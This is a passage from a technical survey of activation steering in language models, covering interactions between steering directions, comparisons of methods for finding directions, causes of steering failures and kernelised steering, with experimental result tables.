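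In a separate comparison of six autoencoders for Gemma-3 1B, prompts with higher single-effect residuals also had more predictions with the wrong sign (correlations of 0.27 to 0.43). Reconstruction error was only weakly correlated with these mistakes (−0.11 to −0.01), so explained variance is a poor guide to whether effects are additive.

### Combining steering directions

Single effects explained the output much less well when Ma and colleagues added directions instead of removing latents. They tested 1,024 combinations of 16 published steering directions for Llama-3.1 8B on 1,400 exam questions from MMLU-Pro and measured the share of correct answers. Single effects left 64% of the variance in that share unexplained. Including the effects of pairs reduced this to 39% and raised rank fidelity from 0.587 to 0.779.

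The two experiments differ in several ways, and no test separates the effects of these differences. One difference is the size of the edit. Removing latents takes away part of an activation the model produced, and later layers may respond almost linearly to such a change. If the output is a smooth function of the activation, scaling a small edit by $t$ scales single effects by $t$ and pairwise interactions by $t^2$. Halving the removed contributions did lower the residual in eight of nine settings.

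The number of layers also matters. The removed latents all came from one layer, while the steering directions were applied at 16, so later directions acted on activations that earlier ones had already changed. In the removal experiment, residuals were usually lower when fewer layers remained. For name copying in Mistral, the residual fell from 0.177 at layer 8 to 0.020 at layer 24. The residual fell similarly for the random mixtures, so the decline was not specific to the autoencoder.

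The output scale probably contributes too. A logit difference changes smoothly, whereas an exam answer changes only when another option scores higher. If either of two directions can correct the same answer, using both adds nothing. The effect of adding pairs also varied by subject, raising rank fidelity from 0.32 to 0.71 in chemistry but lowering it in four of the 14 subjects. Overfitting is a likely cause of those drops, because each subject had only 100 questions.

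### Comparing steering directions

*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) compares five ways to find a steering direction for each of 512 concepts, which were fears, moods, places to love, fields of expertise and famous personas. For each concept, the researchers took 400 prompts, half of which began with an instruction, such as to play someone who is afraid of marriage. They used each method to look for a direction that separated the prompts with the instruction from those without it. They then added this direction to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B while the model answered five questions without the instruction, and GPT-4o judged whether the answers expressed the concept.

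| Method | Usual token (%) | Token chosen by attention (%) | Also with graded labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFM | 49.3 | 78.2 | 94.8 |
| Difference in means | 42.1 | 74.4 | – |
| PCA of paired differences | 40.9 | 73.8 | – |
| Logistic regression | 44.6 | 69.7 | – |
| Linear regression | 40.2 | 50.8 | 83.5 |

The middle column uses, at each block, the token that attends most to the instruction. Choosing the token this way mattered far more than the choice of method, and it raised the score for difference in means by 32 points. With this token, the RFM scored only 3.8 points higher than difference in means. Almost all of that gap came from fields of expertise, where the RFM scored 78.6% and difference in means scored 61.0%. Difference in means scored slightly higher on fears.

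Graded labels replace "instruction present" with the amount of attention from the token to the instruction. Davarmanesh and colleagues did not try them with difference in means, which could be done simply by weighting each prompt by its label, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the best score in the last column depends on using a kernel. Graded labels didn't always help. In Llama-3.1-70B, they lowered the RFM's score from 83.0% to 72.5% with the original prompts, and the two kinds of label scored about the same only when there were three times as many prompts.

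All these scores are optimistic because they use the best answer to each question from six to ten steering strengths. If each strength had an independent 20% chance of working, at least one of six would work 74% of the time. Trying more strengths doesn't explain the gain from graded labels, because ordinary labels still averaged 78% with the same ten strengths.

Hsu and colleagues let the strength depend on the activation. Their method replaces $h$ with

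$$h + (c^\top h + c_0)\, d ,$$

where $d$ is a fixed direction, and $c$ and $c_0$ are learned from ten example answers. The table shows the average success rate over four models and 11 tasks, which included translation and step-by-step arithmetic.

| Direction | Fixed strength (%) | Adaptive strength (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RFM | 66.2 | 79.3 |
| Difference in means | 66.6 | 76.4 |
| Logistic regression | 68.0 | 76.1 |
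| Random | 28.8 | 61.9 |

At a fixed strength, the RFM had no advantage over the simpler methods. Adaptive strength helped most on complex tasks. With RFM directions, it raised success from 42% to 76% on arithmetic, but only from 86% to 87.5% on making text more positive.

The random direction reached 61.9%, so successful steering should not be treated as evidence for a feature. The learned strengths contain one weight for every unit at every block, so training can produce the behaviour even if the direction is unrelated to it.

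### Why steering fails on some inputs

A steering direction that works on average can have no effect or the opposite effect on some inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied difference-in-means steering on 36 sets of questions about a chat model's behaviour and personality. Each training pair contained one answer that showed the behaviour (positive) and one that did not (negative). Steering was more reliable when the differences between the paired activations pointed in similar directions, and when the activations for positive and negative examples were well separated along the line between their means.

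Both patterns make sense if a behaviour has more than one form. Suppose that half of the pairs differ by $(1,3)$ and the other half by $(1,-3)$. Their average is $(1,0)$, which has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with either difference. Steering along this average leaves out the second component, which is most of the change in each form.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) also found that simple measures of separation correlate with steering success in several model families, after controlling for major confounders. Analysts can use these measures to identify cases where steering may fail. The correlations don't show that better separation would make steering work, since a vaguely defined behaviour could cause both poor separation and poor steering.

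*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) examined individual steering failures. The most common type made up 30–90% of failures, depending on the model family. In these cases, the activation had a negative projection onto the steering direction, which the paper takes to mean that the model does not encode the concept for that prompt. But other features can also make the projection negative. In the four-sentence example, the short French sentence has a negative projection onto the language direction because its length affects the projection more than its language does. Another 10–27% of failures occurred in layers where the model was very sensitive to small disturbances, and steering had almost no effect in those layers.

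### Kernelised steering

If a behaviour has several forms, the added vector may need to depend on the activation. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues, 2026) does this with a kernel $k$ and two sets of stored activations, $a_i$ without the behaviour and $b_j$ with it. The score of an activation $x$ is its average similarity to the second set minus its average similarity to the first:

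$$\Pi(x) = \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_j k(x,b_j) - \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_i k(x,a_i) .$$

Steering moves $x$ a chosen distance in the direction that increases this score fastest. With the dot product as kernel, that direction is the difference in means for every $x$. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth $s$, it is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n_B}\sum_j k(x,b_j)(b_j-x) - \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_i k(x,a_i)(a_i-x) .$$

Each stored example with the behaviour pulls the activation towards it, and each example without the behaviour pushes the activation away. The kernel $k$ gives nearby examples more influence. Suppose activations with the behaviour lie at −2 and 2, and those without it lie at 0. The difference in means is zero, but with $s = 1$ the kernel moves an activation at 0.5 to the right and one at −0.5 to the left, each towards the nearer of the two groups with the behaviour.

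This advantage shrinks when all stored examples are about equally similar to $x$, as happens with a Gaussian kernel on random high-dimensional data. The $x$ terms then cancel, and the formula reduces to the difference in means. Kernelised steering can therefore help only if similarities vary enough to show which examples are relevant.

Abdullaev and colleagues tested six behaviours, such as flattery and a preference for immediate rewards, on multiple-choice questions. They used validation questions to choose the layer, strength and kernel.

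| Method | Gemma-2-9B: behaviour (%) | Gemma-2-9B: general ability (%) | Mistral-7B: behaviour (%) | Mistral-7B: general ability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 21.8 | 71.7 | 31.7 | 69.7 |
| Difference in means | 80.5 | 59.0 | 66.3 | 58.8 |
| Gaussian kernel | 82.5 | 58.7 | 70.5 | 62.6 |
| Best kernel on validation questions | 83.9 | 56.5 | 81.3 | 62.3 |

The behaviour columns give the average probability of the target answer. On Gemma, the kernels improved only slightly on difference in means, and a method that divides the activations into clusters did slightly better, at 84.4%. On Mistral, choosing among five kernels gave a gain of 15 points, but the Gaussian kernel alone gave only 4. Each behaviour had 50 validation and 50 test questions, so small differences are uncertain.

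The method also worked outside language. In an image generator, it produced a requested visual style more strongly than a linear method did at most of the strengths tested, while the pictures still matched their original descriptions.

*Curveball Steering* (2026) instead applies PCA in the feature space of a polynomial kernel, moves the activation there, and converts the result back. The conversion is approximate because a point in that feature space may not correspond to any activation. Abdullaev and colleagues avoid this conversion by moving the activation itself, but their steered activations can still be unnatural. Every version in the table lowered general ability by at least seven points, and the experiments did not test whether the new answers came from the model's usual mechanism.
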